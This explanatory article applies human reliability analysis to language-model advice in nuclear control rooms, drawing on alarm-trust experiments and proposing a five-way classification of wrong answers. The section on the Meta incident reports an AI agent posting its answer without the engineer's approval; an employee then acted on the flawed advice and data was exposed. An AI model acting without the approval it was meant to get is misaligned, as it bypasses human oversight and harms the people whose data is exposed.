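# Kinds of wrong answer from language models and how human reliability analysis should model them

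## What is a human failure event, and how can a language model's answer lead to one?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a set of methods for identifying how people can fail in a task and estimating how likely each failure is. It developed mainly in nuclear power, where the safety of a reactor can depend on a few operators in a control room doing the right thing within minutes. Operators have traditionally relied on instruments, alarms, written procedures and each other's advice. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, add a new source of information, which an operator can question and get answers from in ordinary sentences. Those answers can be wrong in several ways. A model can invent a procedure step, leave out a real one, use a procedure that is out of date or meant for other equipment, give a slightly wrong number, or correctly answer a question the operator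 did not mean to ask. An operator's chances of noticing the mistake may differ from one kind to the next, so an analyst who treats them all as "AI error" could easily misjudge the risk.

Nuclear plants have already begun to adopt such tools. In November 2024, the software company Atomic Canyon announced that it had installed a generative AI system at the Diablo Canyon plant in California (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). In August 2026, the company and its industry partners opened a second product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), to commercial plants across the fleet. NIVA is meant to help plant operators search huge collections of documents when they make decisions and solve problems, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that Atomic Canyon is also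 building a troubleshooting module, which is meant to diagnose equipment faults alongside plant engineers after a restricted pilot. Diagnosing a fault is much closer than finding a document to the kind of judgement that HRA studies.

### From a risk model to one operator action

HRA is mostly used as part of a larger model, the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first developed PRAs of nuclear power plants in the 1970s. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) breaks risk down into what can go wrong, how often it happens, and what the consequences are.

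Analysts answer these questions with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches wherever a system or a crew could succeed or fail. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. An NRC glossary of risk terms gives the example of a parachute jump in which the main chute fails, the reserve chute fails, and the jump ends in a casualty. A fault tree starts from one failure on the path, such as the reserve chute's, and traces the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The analyst stops at failures for which data exist. These are the model's basic events, typically equipment out of service and human errors.

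A human failure event is a basic event caused by people. CESS (2026), a draft Chinese standard for nuclear plants, defines it as an event in which a component, system or function fails or becomes unavailable because people did not act or acted inappropriately. An operator who almost flips the wrong switch has not caused a human failure event, because no function is lost and nothing in the risk model changes.

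The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), the manual for an HRA method developed by the agency's staff, includes a worked example called "Operators fail to initiate feed and bleed cooling." In a pressurized-water reactor, water flowing through the core carries heat to the steam generators, large heat exchangers where a separate supply of feedwater carries it away. If both the main and auxiliary feedwater systems fail, the steam generators start to dry out and the core starts to lose its normal means of cooling. The operators can still cool it by pumping water directly into the reactor's coolant system (the feed) and letting coolant escape through relief valves on the pressurizer, the vessel that controls pressure in that system (the bleed).

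At the plant in the example, the cue for action is a water level below 27 percent in any three steam generators, or a pressurizer pressure above 2,335 pounds per square inch. The operators have to detect the cue among several other readings, then diagnose that the reactor has lost its heat sink and that the usual remedies have not worked. The decision is simple on paper, because the emergency procedure tells them to go ahead once the cue appears. The action itself has many steps, which include stopping the reactor coolant pumps, starting the injection, checking pumps and valves, and opening the relief valves. The NRC estimates that the whole response takes 8 to 11 minutes and that the crew has 18 to 22 minutes from the cue. If the crew does not finish in time, the risk model assumes core damage, and the human failure event has occurred.

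The human error probability is the estimated chance of that failure on an occasion that calls for the action. For feed and bleed, the NRC estimates it at 8.2 × 10⁻³, or about one failure in 120 such occasions. The estimate depends on performance-influencing factors, the conditions that make human error more or less likely. IDHEAS-ECA has twenty, including noise, heat, training and fatigue. In the example, emotional stress raises the estimated chance of a failed decision by a fifth. Time pressure triples the estimated chance of a failure in carrying out the steps, because the procedure includes a note to act quickly. The availability and reliability of information is also a factor, but it did not raise the estimate here because the analysts assumed that the control-room readings were complete and reliable. That assumption would be harder to make if the crew were also consulting a language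 model.

Estimates of this kind are safer to read as orders of magnitude than as measurements. Under other reasonable assumptions, the result ranges from 5.5 × 10⁻³ to 1.2 × 10⁻², and SPAR-H, another HRA method, gives 2 × 10⁻² for the same event.

Crews also catch their own mistakes. A recovery opportunity is a cue, check or delay that lets someone notice an error and correct it before it does harm. By the NRC's timings, the feed-and-bleed crew has between 7 and 14 minutes to spare. If an operator opens one relief valve at a plant that needs two, a colleague watching the pressure may notice that it isn't responding as it should, and there may still be time to open the second. The NRC lets analysts take credit for recovery only under four conditions: the course of the accident still allows the crew to go back and do the task correctly, some cue reveals the failure, at least one person has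 the job of watching for that cue, and the cue comes early enough. The agency adds that recovery is less likely if it relies on the same context as the original error. By that reasoning, asking the same model the same question again is a weak check on its answer.

### Errors of omission and errors of commission

An error of omission is a failure to take a required action, such as not starting feed and bleed. An error of commission is taking a wrong action, such as stopping an injection pump that the core needs.

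The human failure events in risk models are mostly omissions, partly because omissions are easier to list. Procedures set out the actions an accident calls for, so an analyst can ask what happens if nobody performs each one, whereas the wrong actions a crew could take are almost endless. The NRC still asks users of IDHEAS-ECA, in section 3.1.2 of the manual, to search for wrong actions, or errors of commission, that affect safety functions. The action should directly disable a system, or part of one, that the scenario requires. There should also be a rational case for thinking that a well-meaning person would take it, usually because they have competing goals or cannot fully judge the consequences.

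Slips get separate treatment. If an operator means to switch off one pump but switches off its neighbour, leaving the first pump running is an omission and stopping the second is a commission. The NRC wants analysts to model the error of commission if it has a cascading effect on the course of the accident, but they can leave it out if it only adds to the operator's workload.

An analyst can set aside many conceivable wrong actions because no trained operator would have a reason to take them, but a plausible wrong answer from a language model may supply a reason. For example, operators learn to avoid filling the pressurizer completely with water. Suppose that during feed and bleed a crew asks a model about a rising pressurizer level, and the answer recommends stopping the injection pumps. The advice fits a goal the operators already have, but following it would cut off the feed. A well-trained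 crew might reject it at once, but the analyst could no longer dismiss the action for lack of a motive. HRA also has a weaker basis for modeling errors of commission like this one than for modeling omissions. The NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021), the parent method of IDHEAS-ECA, lists the treatment of errors of commission among the areas that need further research.

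### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It builds an answer one fragment at a time, adding a likely continuation of the question and the answer so far. Without access to documents, it has only the patterns it learned in training, and the training text may never have included a particular plant's valve numbers and set points. Many workplace tools therefore search a document collection and place the retrieved passages next to the question, so that the model can compose its answer from both. NIVA is one such tool. Plant staff ask it questions in plain language and, according to iGrow News' *Nuclear & Fusion Partnerships* (2026), get answers grounded in source documents, with citations in the text. This is a real improvement because readers can compare the answer with its sources.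 Still, the search can retrieve the wrong document, and the model can misstate the right one. Fluent wording does not show that either step went well, because the model produces true and false sentences by the same process, and they are usually equally well written.

### From a wrong answer to a human failure event

In a risk model, a language model's wrong answer is an input to the operator, like a faulty gauge reading or a false alarm. A human failure event occurs only if someone acts on the answer, or fails to act because of it, and nobody corrects this in time. The plant can keep its function despite a wrong answer: the operator may distrust the answer and ignore it, the instruments may contradict it, or the operator may follow it, see the plant respond in the wrong way and correct the mistake in time.

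A model's error rate is therefore not a human error probability. A model that gets one answer in 200 wrong might cause more failures than one that gets one in 20 wrong, if operators can spot the second model's errors at a glance but the first model's errors are hard to see and operators have stopped checking its answers.

A wrong answer can also lead to either type of human error. The advice to stop the injection pumps would lead to an error of commission. An answer that gave the level for starting feed and bleed as 17 percent instead of 27 could lead to an error of omission, because a crew that waited for the lower level might start too late. "Omission" and "commission" describe what people did, so an answer that lacks a step leads to an error of omission only if an operator leaves the step undone.

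An incident at Meta in March 2026 followed this whole path, though in software operations rather than a control room. The Information first reported it. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as posting messages, to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and an employee acted on it. Meta staff could then see company and user data they were not authorized to view. This lasted almost two hours according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta said the data did not leave the company, according to Knowles's *Meta AI agent exposes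 sensitive data in internal leak* (2026). There was reportedly no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had only provided an answer, and that a human could have given the same bad advice. Clayton said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who followed the advice had "known better, or did other checks."

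This is a fair description of the sequence. In HRA terms, the failure was an employee's error of commission, and the wrong answer was one of its causes. It was probably not the only one, since Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) relays an employee's statement that other security issues added to the severity. A colleague could have given the same advice, but that does not make the two sources equally risky, because a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it, as The Verge points out. Labeling the agent as a bot did not prevent the mistake. Clayton stressed that a disclaimer in the footer identified it as one and that the employee was fully aware of this.

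The correction came after about two hours, and Meta maintains that nobody mishandled user data in the meantime. A feed-and-bleed crew would have had about twenty minutes. Outsiders can't easily judge how hard the "other checks" would have been, because The Verge, ITPro and Knowles call the advice inaccurate, flawed or faulty without describing it. If the agent had invented a setting, the employee might have found out on first trying to use it. But if it had left out a warning about who would gain access, there might have been nothing on the screen to prompt a second look.

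## How do operators recover from false and missed alarms?

Machines gave operators wrong information long before language models existed, and alarms are the case researchers know best. An alarm system monitors a measurement, such as the temperature of a pump bearing, and sounds when the value crosses a threshold. Experiments have shown in some detail what people do when the system is wrong and what helps them notice, so alarms are a good baseline for judging wrong answers from language models.

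### The four outcomes of an alarm

A dangerous condition is either present or absent, and the alarm either sounds or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. Sounding when the condition is present is a hit, and sounding when it is absent is a false alarm. Silence when the condition is present is a missed alarm, or miss, and silence when it is absent is a correct silence.

Signal detection theory, the usual mathematical treatment of these outcomes, distinguishes a detector's sensitivity from its threshold. Sensitivity is how well the measurement separates danger from normal operation, and a better sensor can improve it. The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the alarm sounds. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases missed ones, and lowering it does the opposite.

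Suppose a leak detector makes 100,000 checks and a leak is present in 100 of them. With a low threshold, its alarm sounds for 95 percent of the leaks and 2 percent of the checks without a leak. With a higher threshold, it sounds for 80 percent of the leaks and 0.2 percent of the checks without a leak.

| Threshold | Hits | Missed alarms | False alarms | Correct silences | Share of alarms that are real |
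|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 97,902 | 4.5% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 200 | 99,700 | 29% |

The higher threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses four times as many leaks. Most alarms are false at either setting, because checks without a leak outnumber checks with one by 999 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that this happens even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds. A plant must therefore accept many false alarms to catch nearly every leak.

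The last column of the table is the alarm's positive predictive value, the chance that a condition is real when the alarm sounds. The negative predictive value is the chance that there is no such condition when the alarm is silent, which here is above 99.9 percent at both settings. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that these two values matter most for behaviour because operators can learn them from experience. Operators have no similar sense of the detector's hit rate.

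### Compliance and reliance

An operator can trust an alarm system in two ways. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is staying passive when it is silent. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) found signs of this distinction in an experiment where students used a warning light to help control a simulated production process. The students adjusted only partly to how good the warnings were, and they kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) later built a general analysis around the distinction.

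In principle, the two kinds of trust should be independent. A system that often gives false alarms but never misses a problem warrants little compliance but complete reliance, because nothing is wrong when it is silent. Likewise, misses should reduce reliance without affecting compliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (published in *Human Factors* in 2007), tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 30-second trials the gauge left its permitted range (a failure), and the student had to press a key as quickly as possible. One group worked without help, and the other three had a spoken alert. The second group's alert was perfect. The third group's caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40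 trials without one. The fourth group's never gave a false alarm but caught only 8 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

False alarms slowed responses to real ones. Students whose alert was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds on average to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alert. Misses did not slow responses; students whose alert missed most failures took 0.37 seconds when it did sound.

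This fits the theory, but the false alarms also damaged reliance. The alert never missed a failure, so students had no reason to watch the gauge while it was silent. Yet in those quiet periods they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect alert, probably because they kept glancing at the gauge. They were also worse than students with no alert at telling failures from normal readings.

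The experiment had only eight students per group and a failure about once a minute, so its conditions were very different from those in a control room. Other laboratory results are mixed. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a red or green cue before each image. When a quarter of the red cues were false, the students gave the green cues no measurable weight, although 90 percent of the green cues were correct. They relied on the green cues when only 5 percent of the red cues were false. Changing the accuracy of the green cues made no difference to compliance with the red cues.

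Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more easily than misses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the students in the image search got feedback after every trial and so learned of both kinds of error. They may have been more afraid of missing a target. Manzey and colleagues, however, found no such spillover. Their students trusted a green light that was right at least 86 percent of the time, however many false alarms the red light gave. Evidently, false alarms can harm both kinds of trust but don't always.

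### Automation bias

The alert in Dixon's experiment was so poor that students had good reason to check it. People have less reason to check a system that is usually right, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for information themselves. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes how this bias leads to both types of human error. People fail to act because the system gave no warning, or they follow its wrong guidance despite contrary evidence.

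Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. According to the fuller account in Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, 80 students flew simulated flights in which they had to follow a target, watch gauges and respond to points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong prompt on six.

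Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). When the aid gave a wrong prompt, students followed it 65 percent of the time, although a correct reading was on the same screen. The aid was still useful overall. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, students with the aid gave about 83 right responses, compared with 72 for students without it.

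Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake as students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning display falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

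Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people who followed the computer had seen the gauges and preferred the computer, or had not looked at the gauges. In one scenario, 61 students imagined supervising a reactor whose computer indicated an emergency shutdown while the gauges showed nothing wrong, or the reverse. When the students had both pieces of information, they showed no general preference for the computer and tended to side with whichever source indicated a shutdown. This suggests that many people who follow a wrong prompt have not taken in the evidence against it, although making a choice on paper is much easier than watching several displays at once.

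HRA often relies on a colleague to catch an operator's error. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with the second member of each pair helping to monitor the displays while also doing arithmetic problems. The pairs, however, missed as many events and followed as many wrong prompts as the students who worked alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt did not help either. Only training people about automation bias itself helped. It cut the number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them catch events that the aid failed to announce.

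### Recovering from a false alarm

An operator can correct a false alarm by checking for the fault it indicates. If the alarm indicates a high temperature in a pump bearing, the operator can look at the temperature reading. If the reading is normal, a second instrument, such as a vibration gauge, can help show whether the alarm or the reading is wrong. If the alarm is wrong, the operator can dismiss it and report the faulty sensor. This process can fail if the operator acts before checking, as the pilots did, or if the alarm and the reading depend on the same sensor, in which case they will agree even when both are wrong.

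Each false alarm makes operators a little less likely to check the next one. After many false alarms, people respond to true ones slowly or not at all, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues studied it in a simulated chemical plant, where students had to decide whether to send containers back for rework when a red light signalled poor quality. When only one alarm in ten was real and the students had no way to check, they ended up acting on about 16 percent of alarms. Ignoring most alarms made sense, because ignoring all of them would have been right nine times out of ten and left more time for other work. In a real plant, however, missing the one true alarm could have serious consequences.

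The effect almost disappeared when students could check an alarm against reliable data. Each check took about eight seconds and kept them from another task. Even so, when only one alarm in ten was real, they checked nearly every alarm and made the right decision 98 percent of the time. When seven in ten were real, they were right only 82 percent of the time because they more often acted without checking. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little, but the workload from other tasks mattered. This is a concern for control rooms, where an accident can bring many alarms and tasks at once.

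These results are fairly encouraging about recovery from false alarms. People will tolerate many false alarms if a check is quick, reliable and close at hand. They may check an alarm less if it is usually right than if it is usually wrong.

### Recovering from a missed alarm

After a missed alarm, the operator has no prompt to look for a problem, so recovery depends on other evidence and usually takes longer. Suppose that a cooling-water tank starts to leak and its low-level alarm fails. An operator on a routine scan of the panels may notice that the level is lower than an hour ago, or that a pump is working harder than usual. If nobody notices either, the falling level will eventually affect something with its own alarm, such as the temperature of the equipment that the water cools. The physical process keeps producing evidence, so a miss rarely stays hidden for ever. HRA should therefore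 assess whether the evidence arrives while there is still time to act.

The cue to recover can arrive too late, or the operators can fail to recognize it. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by NRC staff members Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, describes a simulator study that used a harder version of the feed-and-bleed scenario. The crews had to start feed and bleed when the water level in two steam generators fell below 12 percent. But two of the three level readings were stuck at 16 and 14 percent, so the cue never appeared on the displays. Seven of the ten crews failed to start feed and bleed when the real levels reached the limit. They were also busy trying to restore the water supply by another route, which was failing because of a degraded pump.

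This was a pair of wrong readings rather than a silent alarm, but the crews faced the same difficulty because a dangerous condition was present without its usual cue. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the indication for the pressurizer's relief valves similarly showed them as closed when one was open. Xing and colleagues use this as an example of an indicator that can show the position a control system has demanded instead of the equipment's actual state.

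A second source of information helps operators recover only if something prompts them to use it, and HRA estimates depend heavily on how obviously wrong the first source looks. For an earlier NRC method, six experts judged how often a licensed crew would fail to turn to another source when its main source of information was incorrect. They estimated a probability of 0.012 if the main source was obviously wrong and 0.32 if it was not, which is about 27 times as high. These are expert judgements, not counts of real failures, but the experiments found an effect in the same direction.

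### What a free-text answer changes

Models of how people respond to alarms assume that the signal has only a few possible values, that the state of the plant determines whether the signal was right, and that repeated checks show how often it is wrong. The leak detector meets all three conditions because it either sounds or doesn't, there either is a leak or isn't, and 100,000 checks are enough to fill in the table of how often it is right and wrong.

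A language model's answer can vary in too many ways to fit into any one of the four boxes. It may contain nine correct statements and one wrong one, or it may be correct throughout but lack a warning. It also mixes the two kinds of trust that Meyer separated. An operator who follows a five-step answer complies with those steps and, at the same time, relies on the answer not to have left out a sixth. With an alarm, sound and silence come at different times, so the operator can treat them differently.

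Operators can check only some of a model's answers against the state of the plant. If a model gives the current pressure in a tank, a gauge can show whether it is right. If it gives the pressure at which operators should open a valve under a procedure, no gauge can show whether the number is right, because it has to match the written procedure. The plant may give no sign of the error until someone has acted on it. Whether an answer is right can also depend on what the operator meant to ask, which no instrument measures.

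Repeated trials can still show how far to trust a language model, but they work less well than they do for an alarm. A developer can ask a model a thousand questions and count the wrong answers, but the result applies only to those questions and that version of the model. An operator in an unusual accident may well ask a question that was not tested, or word a tested one differently and get a different answer. Operators also have fewer chances to learn from experience how far to trust the tool. In Dixon's experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial, so a student could learn within minutes how the alert tended to err. An operator who acts on a slightly wrong answer without consequences may never find out that it was wrong.

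## What kinds of wrong answer are there, and how are they told apart?

Wrong answers from language models need their own classification, and researchers have sorted them differently for different purposes. When an operator asks a model about a procedure, most wrong answers are of five kinds: fabrication, missing content, an outdated or misapplied procedure, a wrong number, and a misread question.

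### One question and five wrong answers

Suppose that an operator at a fictional plant is about to cool a thick-walled steel vessel and asks a language model for the cooldown limit. The limit exists because the surface next to the coolant cools and shrinks before the rest of the wall, which strains the steel. Step 14 of the current procedure, revision 5, requires the operator to confirm that valve V-12 is open and then allows cooling at up to 50 °C per hour. V-12 connects the vessel to a pressure relief line, which must be open because steel becomes more brittle as it cools, making high pressure more dangerous. An interlock automatically keeps the cooling pump from starting while the pressure is too high.

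A correct answer would give both the valve check and the limit. Here is one wrong answer of each kind.

| Kind | The model's answer | The error |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Confirm that V-12 is open, then cool at up to 50 °C per hour. If the interlock blocks the pump, step 14b permits bypassing it. | The procedure has no step 14b. |
| Missing content | Cool at up to 50 °C per hour. | The limit is right, but the valve check is missing. |
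| Outdated or misapplied procedure | Under revision 4, confirm that V-12 is open, then cool at up to 80 °C per hour. | This was correct until revision 5 replaced revision 4. |
| Wrong number | Under revision 5, confirm that V-12 is open, then cool at up to 60 °C per hour. | The limit in revision 5 is 50 °C per hour. |
| Misread question | The limit for this vessel is 70 °C per hour. | This is the correct limit for heating the vessel up. |

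A fabrication states something with no basis in any source. Many researchers call this a hallucination, but others use that word for almost any false output. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of hospital records for poisoning patients, uses "fabrication" as the more precise term. An answer with missing content is accurate in what it says but lacks a step, condition or warning that the task needs. An outdated or misapplied procedure accurately reflects a real document, but that document has been replaced or applies to other equipment or another plant state. A wrong number is a plausible but incorrect value, unit or limit in an answer that is otherwise right. An answer to a misread question is correct, but the operator meant to ask something else.

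Only the fabrication and the wrong number contain a statement that no real document supports. A program that compared each statement with its source would pass the other three answers.

### A test in five questions

An analyst who has the plant's documents can classify a wrong answer by asking five questions in order and stopping at the first one the answer fails.

1. Did the model answer the question that the operator meant? If not, it is a misread question.
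2. Does the document it used apply here and now? If not, it is an outdated or misapplied procedure.
3. Does every statement have a source? If not, it is a fabrication.
4. Are the values right? If not, it is a wrong number.
5. Does the answer leave out anything that the task needs? If so, it is missing content.

The order matters because each question depends on the answers to the earlier ones. An analyst who checked the values first would mark the 70 °C answer as a wrong number, although 70 °C is what the procedure gives for heating up. The analyst also can't tell whether a step is missing before settling which task and which document to compare the answer with.

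The first question is often the hardest to settle afterwards. If the operator typed "rate limit for the vessel?", the conversation log is consistent with either limit, so the analyst has to ask the operator or work out what the crew was doing at the time. The third question needs some common sense. If the model adds that rapid cooling strains the steel, the addition is true and useful, and it shouldn't count as a fabrication just because the procedure doesn't include it. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* similarly criticizes schemes that treat any addition to the source document as an error. A source can therefore be any sound document or well-established engineering knowledge, but a claim about what a procedure permits needs support in that procedure.

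The test is for analysts who have time to look things up. An operator who could answer all five questions during a cooldown would have little reason to ask the model.

### Mixed and borderline cases

An invented number could be either a fabrication or a wrong number. To decide which, it is more useful to ask whether the source gives any value for that quantity than whether it gives that exact number. Revision 5 gives a cooldown limit, so a limit of 60 °C per hour is a wrong number, although a strict reader would stop at the third question and call it a fabrication because no source gives that figure. If the model also gave a maximum coolant flow and the procedure had no flow limit, the flow figure would be a fabrication.

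Medical records contain examples of both. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a system that recorded a drug strength of 145 mg as 160 mg, which is a wrong number. Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, tested a tool that wrote notes from spoken handovers between the operating room and intensive care. In one handover the speaker described blood loss only as "minimal", and the note gave it as "minimal (~50 mL)". The 50 mL is a fabrication because the speaker gave no figure.

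Some words and labels work like values, so the same rule suits them. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as severe when the condition was moderate. The physicians' feedback was counted as a report of hallucination, but the error is closer to a wrong number because the record contained a grade and the summary gave a different one. An answer that named valve V-21 instead of V-12 would be the same kind of error.

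A statement that reverses the source, such as "V-12 need not be open", is a fabrication. The label fits a little awkwardly because the procedure does cover the valve, but no source supports the claim. The study of poisoning records also counts content as fabrication when the patient's data contradict it.

The document an answer cites can change which kind of wrong answer it is. Suppose the model gives the old limit of 80 °C per hour but attributes it to revision 5. The number may well have come from revision 4, but an operator who opens revision 5 will find a limit of 50, just as with the 60 °C answer. It is therefore best to judge an answer by the document it cites, which makes this a wrong number. If the answer cites nothing, the analyst can look for a real document that it matches. If it cites a "revision 6" that does not exist, it is a fabrication, because the second question applies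 only to real documents. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) blurs the line between fabricated and outdated documents with its example of a model that quotes a "non-existent or outdated" treatment protocol. The two are quite different for an operator, who can find only the outdated protocol in an archive.

An answer that gives a retired step can also lack a new warning. Suppose revision 5 introduced the V-12 check, so an answer faithful to revision 4 gives the old limit and omits the check. The test stops at the second question and labels the answer as outdated. That label is usually enough, because an operator who opens revision 5 will find both the new limit and the check. But an operator who remembers that the limit is now 50 might correct the number without opening revision 5, and would still miss the valve check.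 If that could happen, the analyst should record missing content as a second error.

One answer can contain several unrelated errors, and the analyst can run the test on each. An answer that covers only part of a question has missing content, as long as the part it covers is what the operator meant.

### How existing classifications divide the same errors

The most detailed counts come from medicine, where language models already write many clinical notes. CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI) is a framework and software platform for checking notes that a model has written from the transcript of a consultation. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as text that the transcript does not support and an omission as relevant detail missing from the note. The paper divides hallucinations into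 fabrications, negations (the note reverses a relevant fact), causality errors (the note gives a cause that nobody stated) and contextual errors (the note mixes unrelated topics). An error is major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise.

CREOLA's categories suit a task with one source and one standing instruction. The transcript is always the right document and always current, so CREOLA has no category for an outdated procedure. Nobody asks a question, so the model cannot misread one. CREOLA would count an incorrect dose as a hallucination, not as a separate kind of error.

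Hose, Handley and colleagues propose a broader scheme in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, published in *BMJ Quality & Safety*. It first separates errors at the input stage from errors at the output stage. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, define four types of output error in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*: omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. The last type covers output that is technically correct but inappropriate in context. Both the heat-up limit and the retired 80 °C limit could fit this type, although an operator would discover those two mistakes in different ways.

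Hildebrandt's *Hallucination*, an undated web page, is the closest of the three to nuclear work. It lists factual errors, such as wrong set points and incorrect procedure references; logical errors, in which invalid reasoning appears sound; entity errors, such as confusing two similar procedures; and fabrications. All four are kinds of factually wrong output, so the list leaves out answers that are correct but incomplete or irrelevant.

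| Kind | CREOLA | BMJ scheme, with Biro's output types | Hildebrandt's types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Yes | Yes, as an addition | Yes |
| Missing content | Yes, as an omission | Yes, as an omission | No |
| Outdated or misapplied procedure | No | Only as wrong output or irrelevant text | Partly, as a factual or entity error |
| Wrong number | Only as a hallucination | Only as wrong output | Only as a factual error |
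| Misread question | No | Partly, as irrelevant text or an input error | No |

Other schemes each cover some of the missing kinds. Kim and colleagues have a separate group for outdated references. They also give an example of a model adding an unrecognized step to gallbladder surgery, which is much like step 14b. *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues, 2025) includes "misunderstanding the question" among its nine most specific error types. Researchers have therefore seen all five kinds before, though these schemes do not separate all five.

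### How often each kind occurs

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, each with a different set-up and the same number of consultations, and obtained 450 notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47 percent) contained a hallucination, and the reviewers rated 84 of these (44 percent) as major. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly omitted 1,712 (3.45 percent), and 286 of these omissions (16.7 percent) were major.

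The two headline rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly understates the gap. There were about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note. The paper stresses that a given hallucination was more likely to be major than a given omission, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. An analyst who concentrated on hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

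Fabrications in CREOLA's narrow sense made up 43 percent of the hallucinations, and negations made up another 30 percent. Notes that clinicians wrote had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions.

Hose and colleagues found 45 errors in a chatbot's answers to 27 medical questions from patients, and 42 percent were omissions. They rated the clinical significance of half the errors as low, a quarter as moderate and a quarter as high. These figures are closer to an operator's situation than CREOLA's because the model was answering questions, but 27 questions is a very small sample. The same paper reports 66 errors in a simulated test of an AI scribe, a tool that writes notes from a recorded consultation, and 83 percent of those were omissions. The scribe figures match those for one of the two products in Biro and colleagues, so the papers should probably not count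 as independent evidence. Only 54 percent of the other product's errors were omissions, and a quarter were irrelevant or misplaced text.

Omissions are not always the most common error. In the test by Jalilian and colleagues, 7 of 18 errors were wrong output and 5 were omissions, mostly because the system misheard medical terms. The medication-history system recorded 46 of 2,160 items incorrectly, and only 10 of those were omissions. Both tools filled in set fields, which may make omissions less likely than in a free summary. But when Asgari and colleagues first had their model fill in a structured form, they counted 61 major omissions, which they eliminated only after rewriting the instructions several times.

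That result is also a reason not to quote any of these figures as a model's error rate. In another experiment, Asgari and colleagues had the same model extract a list of facts before writing each note. Compared with an earlier set-up, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, over 25 notes each time. All the authors worked for Tortus AI and were trying to improve its note-writing product, so they had an interest in the outcome, although they published the failures as well as the successes.

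The data on misread questions are the weakest. Kenaston and colleagues found that GPT-4 made errors in 23.1 percent of its responses about cancer patients' notes. Misunderstandings of the question were rare in their first set of 600 responses, but a team of specialists had written and refined those questions in advance. A hurried operator's questions are likely to be shorter and more ambiguous, so misunderstandings could be more common in a control room.

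Most of these results come from old models. Asgari and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and Kenaston and colleagues also used GPT-4. The scribes in Biro's study were on sale by January 2025. Newer models have far more knowledge, but recent benchmarks mainly count false statements, and their results depend heavily on the task.

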